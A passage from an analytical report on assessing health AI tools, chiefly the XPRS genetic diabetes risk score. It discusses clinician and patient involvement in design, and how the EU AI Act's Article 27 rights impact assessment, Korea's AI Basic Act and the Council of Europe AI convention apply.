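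Doctors may treat an unvalidated risk score as a diagnosis or act on it automatically, especially if the screen shows one number without its uncertainty. The group recommended showing how uncertain the score is, stating what doctors should not use it for, and leaving them free to overrule it. The trustworthy AI assessors can look for these safeguards when they assess human oversight. If a doctor simply follows the score, it may be unclear who made the decision and who is accountable for it.

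In a rights assessment, the same finding helps assessors estimate the probability of harm. Suppose XPRS gives seriously misleading scores to 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients. If doctors first order a glucose test for 80 of them, and the test exposes the problem each time, the other 20 face the consequences. In a second clinic with the same number of errors, doctors order the test first for only 20, so 80 patients face the consequences and the risk of harm is four times as high. Assessors need clinicians to explain what doctors usually do with such a result, and preferably data to confirm it.

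People who join a biobank study differ from ordinary patients, for instance in their access to care and their willingness to seek it. The group therefore asked for tests on independent data and in routine care before any wider use.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a high score flags 30% of the people who will develop diabetes and 8% of those who won't. In a research cohort of 1,000 people, 200 will develop it. The score flags 60 of them and 64 others, so 48% of the people flagged will develop diabetes. Among 1,000 younger patients at a clinic, only 50 will develop it. The score flags 15 of them and 76 others, so only 16% of the people flagged will develop diabetes. The 30% and 8% could also be different at the clinic, which would make the research result an even poorer guide.

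A clinic's doctors will know if its patients are unusually young, but the developers may not. Trustworthy AI assessors can use this information to decide which further accuracy tests the tool needs. Rights assessors can use it to estimate how many people will get a false alarm and whether most of them belong to one group, which helps them judge scope and equality.

Beuthan and colleagues say this work mainly changed priorities. The discussions reinforced the view that explanation should be a main design goal rather than an extra. They do not report a revised version of XPRS, and the health care group offered its findings as input for further design rather than as final advice to clinics.

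### Whether involving clinicians makes a tool better

The skin cancer and XPRS cases show that clinicians can find problems engineers have missed, but it is harder to show that this makes a tool safer or more useful.

Involving clinicians in the design of a tool does not guarantee that it will be effective. Dispatchers at the Copenhagen emergency line helped design the alert, yet the trial found no significant benefit from it. The trial did not compare it with an alert designed without dispatchers, so the alert might have been worse without their help.

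Doctors' opinions of a tool are also a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to make decisions about real patient cases with help from an AI system. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the system recommended doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. When the system explained its recommendations, the clinicians found it more useful and felt more confident in their own decisions, but the explanations did not appear to change how often they agreed with the recommendations.

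The clinicians responded to the advice in four ways. Some ignored it in every decision, and some relied on at least part of it every time. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The fourth group "negotiated", following some parts of a recommendation and changing or delaying others. For example, a doctor might give the recommended fluids but wait before giving the drug.

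This matters for testing XPRS because a doctor might use a high score to justify another glucose test but ignore it when deciding on medication. A study that recorded only whether the doctor "accepted" the score would miss the difference. Sivaraman and colleagues also found that the way the model framed its recommendations made it harder for clinicians to use, a problem that earlier co-design might reveal. But they tested how clinicians respond to a finished tool, not whether involving clinicians in its design improves it.

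Studies of confidence have a similar limit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) supports exAID's original idea that doctors would welcome explanations in familiar terms. However, a doctor can be confident and wrong, so greater confidence benefits patients only if it comes with better decisions.

None of these studies compares a tool that clinicians helped to design with one that developers made without them. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to set up for XPRS. The developers could keep the present version, build another with doctors and patients, and randomly assign clinics to one or the other. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning* recommends comparing doctors who use AI with doctors alone and with the model alone. Adding a group of doctors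 without XPRS would show whether either version is better than an ordinary conversation about risk.

The choice of measure would be important. Suppose 30 of 100 patients left the consultation believing they already had diabetes when their doctor used the original version, compared with 12 of 100 when the doctor used the co-designed one. That would be good evidence for co-design even if the doctors liked both versions equally. A rights assessment could also use the measured probability of needless worry instead of a guess. If the co-designed version took twice as long to explain, the clinic would have to decide whether the improvement was worth the time.

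### Who was missing from the XPRS assessment

Clinicians know most about the patients and decisions they deal with regularly. Judging by the affiliations in the paper, the XPRS team's two physicians worked in infectious diseases and in nephrology (kidney medicine). A kidney specialist sees some of the worst consequences of diabetes and can say how serious they are. But XPRS is mainly for people who don't have diabetes yet, and most of them have no reason to visit a kidney clinic.

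The health care group seems to have recognised this gap, because it advised the developers to consult primary care doctors and endocrinologists, who specialise in hormonal disorders, including diabetes. Primary care doctors see people before they become ill and would probably have to explain many of the scores. They could say, for instance, whether a practice has the time and staff to follow up everyone with a high score. The group's finding that XPRS has no clear clinical role is convincing without input from these two kinds of doctor, but both should help decide what that role will be.

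The team had no patient members, and no patients appear in the meeting log that Beuthan and colleagues published. The team's recommendations for patients therefore rest on what professionals think patients need. The team was probably right that many patients would find a plot of genes confusing, but it could not know what patients would misunderstand, or whether they would prefer a simpler plot or none.

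The explanations are untested, but the team plans a user study of whether they improve understanding, the quality of decisions, and the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. If the team counts only doctors as users, the study could show that doctors understand the plots, but not that patients understand what their doctors tell them. It would be better to observe the conversation between doctor and patient, then ask each patient to explain the result in their own words.

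### Whether doctors can speak for patients

A developer with little time might argue that doctors can represent patients well enough. They have seen many patients, know what tests and treatments involve, and have a professional duty to act in their patients' interests. A few patients in a workshop would know only their own experience and might misunderstand the statistics.

The skin cancer project is a good test of this argument because doctors and patients could want different things from the tool. Many dermatologists fear a lawsuit if they miss a melanoma, so they remove more lesions than they leave in place. Removing a lesion avoids a legal risk for the doctor but means surgery and a scar for the patient. Doctors also disliked storing images that someone could later use against them in court, but the patient representatives wanted copies of all available information for second opinions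 and disputes with insurers.

The project team proposed a test for harm that makes the conflict clearer. It compares the AI system with current practice on missed melanomas and false alarms. The system passes if it makes fewer errors of both kinds and fails if it makes more of both. If it makes fewer of one kind and more of the other, the result depends on how serious each error is.

Suppose doctors examine 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. They currently miss 4 melanomas and remove 180 harmless lesions. With the AI system, they would miss 2 melanomas and remove 280 harmless lesions. Somebody has to decide whether finding two more melanomas justifies 100 more unnecessary operations. The dermatologists on the team considered the harm of treatment rather small, because the cut is usually small and patients don't need a general anaesthetic. The patient representative replied that only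 the patient can judge whether a harm is small. A scar on the face may affect a patient differently from one on the back, even if both operations take the surgeon the same amount of time.

Doctors can reply that their duty of care already requires them to consider this. The specialists in evidence-based medicine appealed to the principle of "first, do no harm". They opposed melanoma screening until good trials showed that it reduced illness or deaths, because it would certainly cause overdiagnosis. They also doubted that patients could make a truly informed choice, since the way doctors present information influences the decision.

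Doctors sometimes have to protect patients from a harm that the patients don't see. *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* cites research in which most patients supported AI for diagnosing skin cancer, and notes that patients might even regard more overdiagnosis as beneficial. If the developers had followed these preferences alone, they could have built a tool that found more harmless melanomas. A doctor who insisted on trial evidence might have served patients better than a survey of what they wanted.

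But the dermatologists had the same duty of care and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that finding dangerous melanomas early was worth many small operations. The duty establishes whose interests doctors must serve, but not how much a particular patient minds a scar or months of worry. It also applies most clearly to a doctor treating a patient, and less clearly to one advising a software project whose future patients are strangers. Doctors can therefore speak for patients on many medical facts, including unwelcome ones, but they need to ask patients how bad the consequences would be.

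Patients can also know facts that their doctors don't. *Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence* (Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues, 2022) describes an advisory group for research on severe mental illness. Nine people applied, and five became fully involved, all with experience of mental illness as patients or carers. One patient suggested studying whether people with bipolar disorder recover kidney function when they stop taking lithium, a drug that can damage the kidneys.

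The patient also warned that some people take lithium only for a few days before a blood test, so that they appear to take it regularly. The researchers had not realized this and adjusted their analysis. Otherwise they could have counted people as taking lithium for years when they had taken it only occasionally. Doctors are badly placed to supply this information because the patients are hiding it from them. The case shows that patients can correct a mistaken assumption about the data, but not that involving them leads to better predictions, because the study's first results were inconclusive.

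With XPRS, patients might tell a researcher that a low score would make them exercise less, or that they would hide a high score from their family. They might never tell a doctor either of these things in a consultation. Both are relevant to the probability of harm, and the second is also relevant to how relatives learn about their own risk.

Inviting one patient would not solve the problem, because patients disagree too. Someone with good insurance and someone who has lost theirs could rate the same leak of genetic data very differently. People who volunteer for an advisory group may also be unusually confident or interested in research, so a team would need to look for people in the groups most at risk.

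Counting online comments is not a good substitute either. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts from 14 medical communities. Human oversight was a concern in 31.6% of the posts, and third-party data sharing in less than 1%. A team that ranked harms by these figures would give very low priority to insurers obtaining genetic scores, even though this could cause a patient to lose health cover. The communities also include clinicians and students, so the figures don't show what patients in particular think.

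Nayan and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that patients and clinicians have different priorities. Patients in 15 focus groups worried about safety, choice, and the integrity and security of their data. Clinicians emphasised training, privacy, accountability and how a tool fits into their work. A team of only clinicians could therefore spend a lot of time on whether XPRS suits a busy practice and very little on whether patients can refuse it.

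The team could use both kinds of knowledge by dividing the work of rating harms. Clinicians can describe what is likely to happen after a misleading score, how often, and whether treatment can reverse the damage. Patients can check that account against their own experience and then rate how serious the consequences would be for them, preferably before they hear the clinicians' ratings. If the two groups disagree, the team should report both ratings and explain which one it used. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) similarly calls for a record of who was consulted and how their values entered the design. For XPRS, this record would show whether patients helped decide what the tool is for or only commented on the colours of the plots.

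## Whether a combined assessment meets the law's requirements for health AI

A team that combines Z-Inspection with HUDERIA decides whom to involve and which steps to complete. However, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations, possibly including hospitals, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. A combined report would supply much of what Article 27 requires, but would not be enough by itself. Article 27 does not apply to many medical tools, probably including XPRS.

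### What Article 27 requires

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a company sold XPRS to a hospital, the company would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is the deployer's job, which makes sense because a company can't know how every hospital will use its product.

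Only some deployers have this duty, according to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*, an online copy of the amended article. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and school admissions, except those for critical infrastructure. Every deployer, including a purely commercial one, must do a FRIA for systems under points 5(b) and 5(c) of the list, which cover credit scoring and life and health insurance.

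The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes how it will use the system, how long it will use it and how often. It identifies the groups this use is likely to affect and the specific harm they might suffer. It also explains how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment the provider has already done. A group of hospitals could therefore assess a tool at one site and reuse most of the work at the next, provided both serve similar patients. If one of the six parts goes out of date, for example because doctors start using the tool for children, the deployer has to update it.

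After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that monitors AI systems under the Act, and submits a completed official template. The deployer may be exempt from this step if the authority has allowed early use of the system for exceptional reasons, such as protecting people's lives. Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve the assessment, so a hospital could submit a poor one and still start using the system.

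The penalty for skipping a FRIA depends largely on national law. The AI Act sets maximum fines for breaching certain duties, including the deployer's general duties under Article 26 but not the duty to carry out a FRIA. Member states must set the penalties for all other infringements themselves.

### The link to the data protection impact assessment

A hospital that processes genetic data on a large scale will usually also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A DPIA examines how processing personal data could put people's rights at risk and what the organisation will do about it. For XPRS, both assessments would cover, for example, who can open a patient's file.

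In 2026, the EU changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Article 27 previously stated only that the FRIA should complement the DPIA. The deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy parts of them into the FRIA. Readers who look up the article online need to check which version they have, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* shows both the old and new wording, while the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, on the European Commission's website, has only the old wording.

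The new rule saves copying only where the DPIA already covers what the FRIA requires. A DPIA might describe how the hospital encrypts genomes but not what happens to a patient whose score is unreliable because of her ancestry. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, puts both assessments in one 64-page document but has separate checks for whether each is necessary. It also has sections on necessity and proportionality and on the opinions of the people whose data the organisation uses. Neither topic is among the six parts of a FRIA, so a hospital that used this template could produce a better assessment than Article 27 requires.

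### The new dates and the draft template

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, the date given in CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). The EU postponed it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before the old deadline. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the necessary authorities.

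| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 15 January 2027 | Public feedback on the draft FRIA template closes |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 27 starts to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices start to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules generally cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union explains that this depends on when the first unit of a model went on the market. An insurer could therefore install a pricing model in 2028 without doing a FRIA, if the same model had been on sale since 2026 and its design had not changed. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, have to comply by August 2030 even for these older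 systems.

Insurers may well retrain such a model every year on new claims. It is not obvious whether retraining counts as a significant change in design, and an insurer that wants to avoid a FRIA has a reason to say it doesn't.

The European Commission's official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is still a draft. The Commission's AI Office developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026. Its questions follow the six parts of the assessment, and a draft notice explains who has to do a FRIA and when. The Commission also invited deployers to test the template on one of their own systems.

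Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it. Even if a hospital has a thorough Z-Inspection report and HUDERIA analysis, it would have to move the relevant findings into the template before submitting them to the authority.

### Why a high-risk medical tool may not need a FRIA

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two main ways. Article 6(1) covers systems that are products, or parts of products with a safety function, if EU product safety laws require an outside body to check them before sale. These laws include the EU's regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests. Article 6(2) covers systems whose intended use appears in Annex III, apart from those that pose no significant risk. Article 27 refers only to Article 6(2).

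Much medical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device, but medical devices are not a category in Annex III, so a hospital can use a high-risk system without having to do a FRIA. The Digital Omnibus left the rules for most high-risk AI in machinery to machinery law, although such AI still counts as high-risk under Article 6(1). It made no such change for medical devices.

Beuthan and colleagues write that when a system is high-risk under Article 6, the deployer's duties include the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. This is too broad because it doesn't distinguish between Article 6(1) and Article 6(2). Any guidance for hospitals that calls for such an assessment for every high-risk system is wrong for the same reason.

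Beuthan and colleagues also write that XPRS would fall "squarely" under Annex III, point 5(b), if it influenced medical recommendations. Point 5(b) concerns people's creditworthiness, which XPRS doesn't assess. The confusion may come from point 5 as a whole, which covers access to essential services and mentions healthcare in point 5(a). If XPRS did belong under point 5(b), even a small private clinic using it would need a FRIA, because the requirement applies to every deployer of a point 5(b) system. In their rights findings, they are more careful and say only that use in the EU would "possibly" lead to a high-risk classification.

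It is also uncertain whether XPRS is legally an AI system. The team's technical experts thought it probably was. The AI Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, but XPRS mostly adds and averages effect sizes that researchers estimated beforehand. If a court decided this was ordinary calculation, the Act would not apply, though data protection and medical device law still would.

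### Three systems on either side of the boundary

| System | Route to high-risk status | Deployer | FRIA under Article 27? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes risk tool sold as a medical device | Article 6(1) | Public hospital | No, unless its intended use is also in Annex III |
| Software that classifies emergency calls | Article 6(2), point 5(d) | Public emergency service | Yes |
| Model that sets individual health insurance premiums | Article 6(2), point 5(c) | Any insurer | Yes |

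The first answer depends on what the diabetes tool is for. If a doctor uses it to explain a patient's risk and suggest a glucose test, nothing in Annex III seems to cover it. But a health authority might buy a version designed to decide who is entitled to a free prevention programme, and admit only people with scores in the top 10%. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare, so the authority would probably need a FRIA, even though the software calculates the same score.

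Annex III has a separate entry for emergency calls. Software like Copenhagen's, which alerts dispatchers to a possible cardiac arrest, fits it well, and Article 27 covers deployers such as public emergency services. The provider would find it hard to argue that the alert poses no significant risk because the dispatcher makes the decision, since the alert is meant to influence how the dispatcher handles a call on which someone's life depends. If it made that argument, it would also have to document its reasons, and the authorities could ask to see them.

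The call software might also be a medical device. The European Union recognises that a system can fall under both Article 6(1) and Annex III, in which case the provider follows the certification procedure for medical devices. This rule covers product approval and doesn't remove the deployer's duties, so an emergency service should not treat a medical device certificate as a substitute for a FRIA.

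The insurer, whether public or private, needs a FRIA if the model assesses and prices the risk of individual customers. A model that only forecasts the insurer's total costs for next year would probably fall outside the entry. A model that selects customers for a free diabetes programme is harder to classify, because it assesses their risk but doesn't set a price.

Taken together, the three cases mean that a hospital could calculate genetic risk scores for 10,000 patients without a FRIA, while an insurer that used the scores to set premiums would need one. This difference is odd but partly reasonable, because losing affordable health cover is a serious harm and the hospital's tool has to pass an outside check that the insurer's model may not need. But a medical device check mainly concerns safety and performance. It may not cover whether patients can refuse to learn their score, or whether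 the police could search the hospital's store of genomes. A DPIA should cover some of these questions, which makes the gap smaller.

CECU criticises Article 27 for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, so national authorities can demand stricter scrutiny before deployment, though they cannot make the Act's rules for providers stricter. If this is right, a government could require its public hospitals to assess medical devices too. A hospital should therefore check national rules before it concludes that it has no duty to do so.

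### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korean law has almost the opposite weakness. It covers medical tools more directly, but does little to make anyone assess them.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, along with an enforcement decree that sets out the details. Beuthan and colleagues discuss only the government's September 2025 draft of the decree, so a company that wants to sell XPRS should consult the version in force.

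The Korean law's main category for risky systems is "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The areas it lists include healthcare services and medical devices. Beuthan and colleagues conclude that XPRS could count as high-impact if hospitals used it or a company built it into a device, but that the research project does not. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean law does not ban any uses of AI outright.

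Article 31 requires companies that provide high-impact AI to tell users about it in advance. Article 34 also requires a risk management plan, a user protection plan, and human supervision. Beuthan and colleagues first say that Article 35 requires companies to do an impact assessment, then say that this is not a strict legal duty and has no strong enforcement behind it. The second description is more accurate, because Article 35 only directs companies to try to assess the impact on fundamental rights beforehand. It also directs public bodies to give priority to products that have been assessed.

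That preference could matter more than the duty, because it would give a company competing for a public hospital's contract a commercial reason to produce an assessment. A combined Z-Inspection and HUDERIA report would be a good start. The hospital would still need to read the report critically, because the company would be assessing its own product in order to sell it.

The two laws also put the main responsibility on different organisations. In Seoul, the company that provides XPRS would be expected to try to assess its impact. In Berlin, Article 27 would make the hospital responsible, but it probably wouldn't apply to XPRS. A company with customers in both cities could write one analysis of the tool, then let each hospital add information about its own patients and procedures.

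Hospitals in South Korea would also have to comply with the Personal Information Protection Act, which treats genetic information as sensitive. The Act's rules on collecting and using a patient's genome still apply in full, even though the duty to assess AI is soft.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence puts its duties on states. Under Article 16, a state that joins must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take into account the severity and likelihood of harm and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights may be affected. They must also continue throughout the system's life and include documentation and monitoring.

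The convention covers public authorities and private organisations that act for them. Each state can choose how to deal with the risks from other private organisations. The convention would therefore cover a public hospital, but the hospital would get its practical instructions from the national or EU law that implements it.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU's ratification in May 2026 counts as only one of the five.

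HUDERIA, which is voluntary, is closer to Article 16 of the treaty than to Article 27 of the AI Act. Both HUDERIA and the treaty include severity, probability and the views of affected people, none of which is a named part of a FRIA. The XPRS team didn't rate severity or consult patients, which would be a bigger problem for a state that wanted to cite the report as good practice under the treaty than for a hospital filling in the six parts of a FRIA.

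### What a combined report would supply

Suppose a public health authority in the EU wants to use XPRS to decide who gets a place in a prevention programme. It would need a FRIA, and could reuse some of the published XPRS assessment. The assessment method could cover nearly everything in Article 27, but the XPRS report covers much less, mainly because no clinic was planning to use the tool.

| Part of the FRIA | Where the combined method covers it | What the XPRS report supplies |
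|---|---|---|
| (a) How the deployer will use the system | Socio-technical scenarios, COBRA scoping | Possible uses, but no actual procedure |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | COBRA, in part | How long the effects could last |
| (c) Groups likely to be affected | List of people with a stake, COBRA | A good general list |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | Issues, COBRA, HUDERIA's risk and impact assessment | Many risks, but little about how likely they are |
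| (e) Human oversight | Oversight requirement, COBRA's deployment questions | Recommendations |
| (f) Response to harm, governance and complaints | HUDERIA's mitigation plan | General recommendations |

Beuthan and colleagues list ways a doctor could use XPRS, but for part (a) the authority would need a procedure for its own programme that sets out who orders the DNA test, who runs the software, who sees the result and what score qualifies someone for a place. The team could not have written this part for anyone, because they found that XPRS has no defined clinical role.

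Part (b) is easy to overlook because it looks like administrative detail, but the duration of use affects how many people could be harmed by errors. Beuthan and colleagues note that a risk profile can follow someone through life, which is the duration of the effect, whereas Article 27 requires a description of the duration of use. If the authority tests 20 people a week for two years, it will test about 2,000. If staff misread one plot in 50, about 40 people could wrongly get or lose a place. The same error rate in a two-month trial would affect three or four.

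The report is most useful for part (c). It names people whose ancestry is not Korean or Japanese, people on low incomes, older people, children and people with little access to genetic testing, among others. But the deployer has to consider its own setting. In a European region, most patients might belong to a group that the Korean team treated as a minority, so the assessment would concern almost everyone rather than a few exceptions.

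Under part (d), the assessment must identify specific risks to the groups in part (c). Beuthan and colleagues provide a helpful starting point by sorting several risks of discrimination by when they might occur, from misdiagnosis in the short term to discrimination by insurers, schools and employers in the long term. The authority must also consider the information that the provider has to supply with a high-risk system, such as the system's known limitations. No such information exists for XPRS yet, because nobody has put it on the market as a high-risk product.

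Article 27 does not require a severity scale, so omitting severity ratings does not automatically make this part incomplete. But part (f) would be hard to write without knowing which harms need the fastest response, so a team that intends to reuse its report for a FRIA should still complete HUDERIA's ratings.

The authority could also test XPRS on its own population. Data protection law can make this difficult, because checking for bias may require data on ethnic origin or health. The European Union has now extended an exception that lets providers and deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Conditions include tight access controls and deleting the data afterwards. The exception does not require anyone to check for bias.

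The XPRS team's advice to let doctors overrule a score is not enough on its own to meet part (e). Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how it will put oversight into practice, following the provider's instructions. The authority would have to name the staff who review scores, give them enough time and say when they may overrule a score. A separate duty in the Act would also require it to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the Digital Omnibus makes clear that it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

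Part (f) needs the most new work. The technical experts proposed suspending XPRS if its accuracy fell too low, but this would work only if somebody had the authority to suspend it. The deployer must also decide who tells patients about an error and where a person who was refused a place can complain. A HUDERIA mitigation plan, which the XPRS team did not write, could set out all of this.

The authority could cite the XPRS report's findings on how the score works, but it would have to write most of the rest of its assessment itself. Article 27 allows deployers to rely on a provider's existing impact assessment in similar cases, so the report might qualify if the tool's developers became its provider. But the report is a general assessment of a Korean prototype, and a European programme that decides who gets care is hardly a similar case.

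Some of the report's most useful material has no obvious place in a FRIA. Its six parts don't cover whether an ordinary blood test would do as well, what good the tool might do, or how the team dealt with a conflict between privacy and accuracy. A deployer that started with the official template might never raise these questions. It would be better to do the combined assessment first, fill in the template from it, and keep the full report for the people who decide whether to use the tool.

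Planning for this can begin during research. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for projects applying for EU research funding, with one questionnaire for researchers and another for the experts who review their projects. Mantelero designed the method to fit the AI Act and notes that the EU's traditional ethics review does not focus specifically on fundamental rights. The document is advice, not official EU guidance. Public authorities about to deploy a system can use ECNL's guide, which has five phases and its own questionnaire.

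A research team that knew a hospital might later need a FRIA could record a few more facts with little extra work, such as which version of the tool it assessed and which patients it considered. The hospital could then see which findings still applied and which it had to check again.
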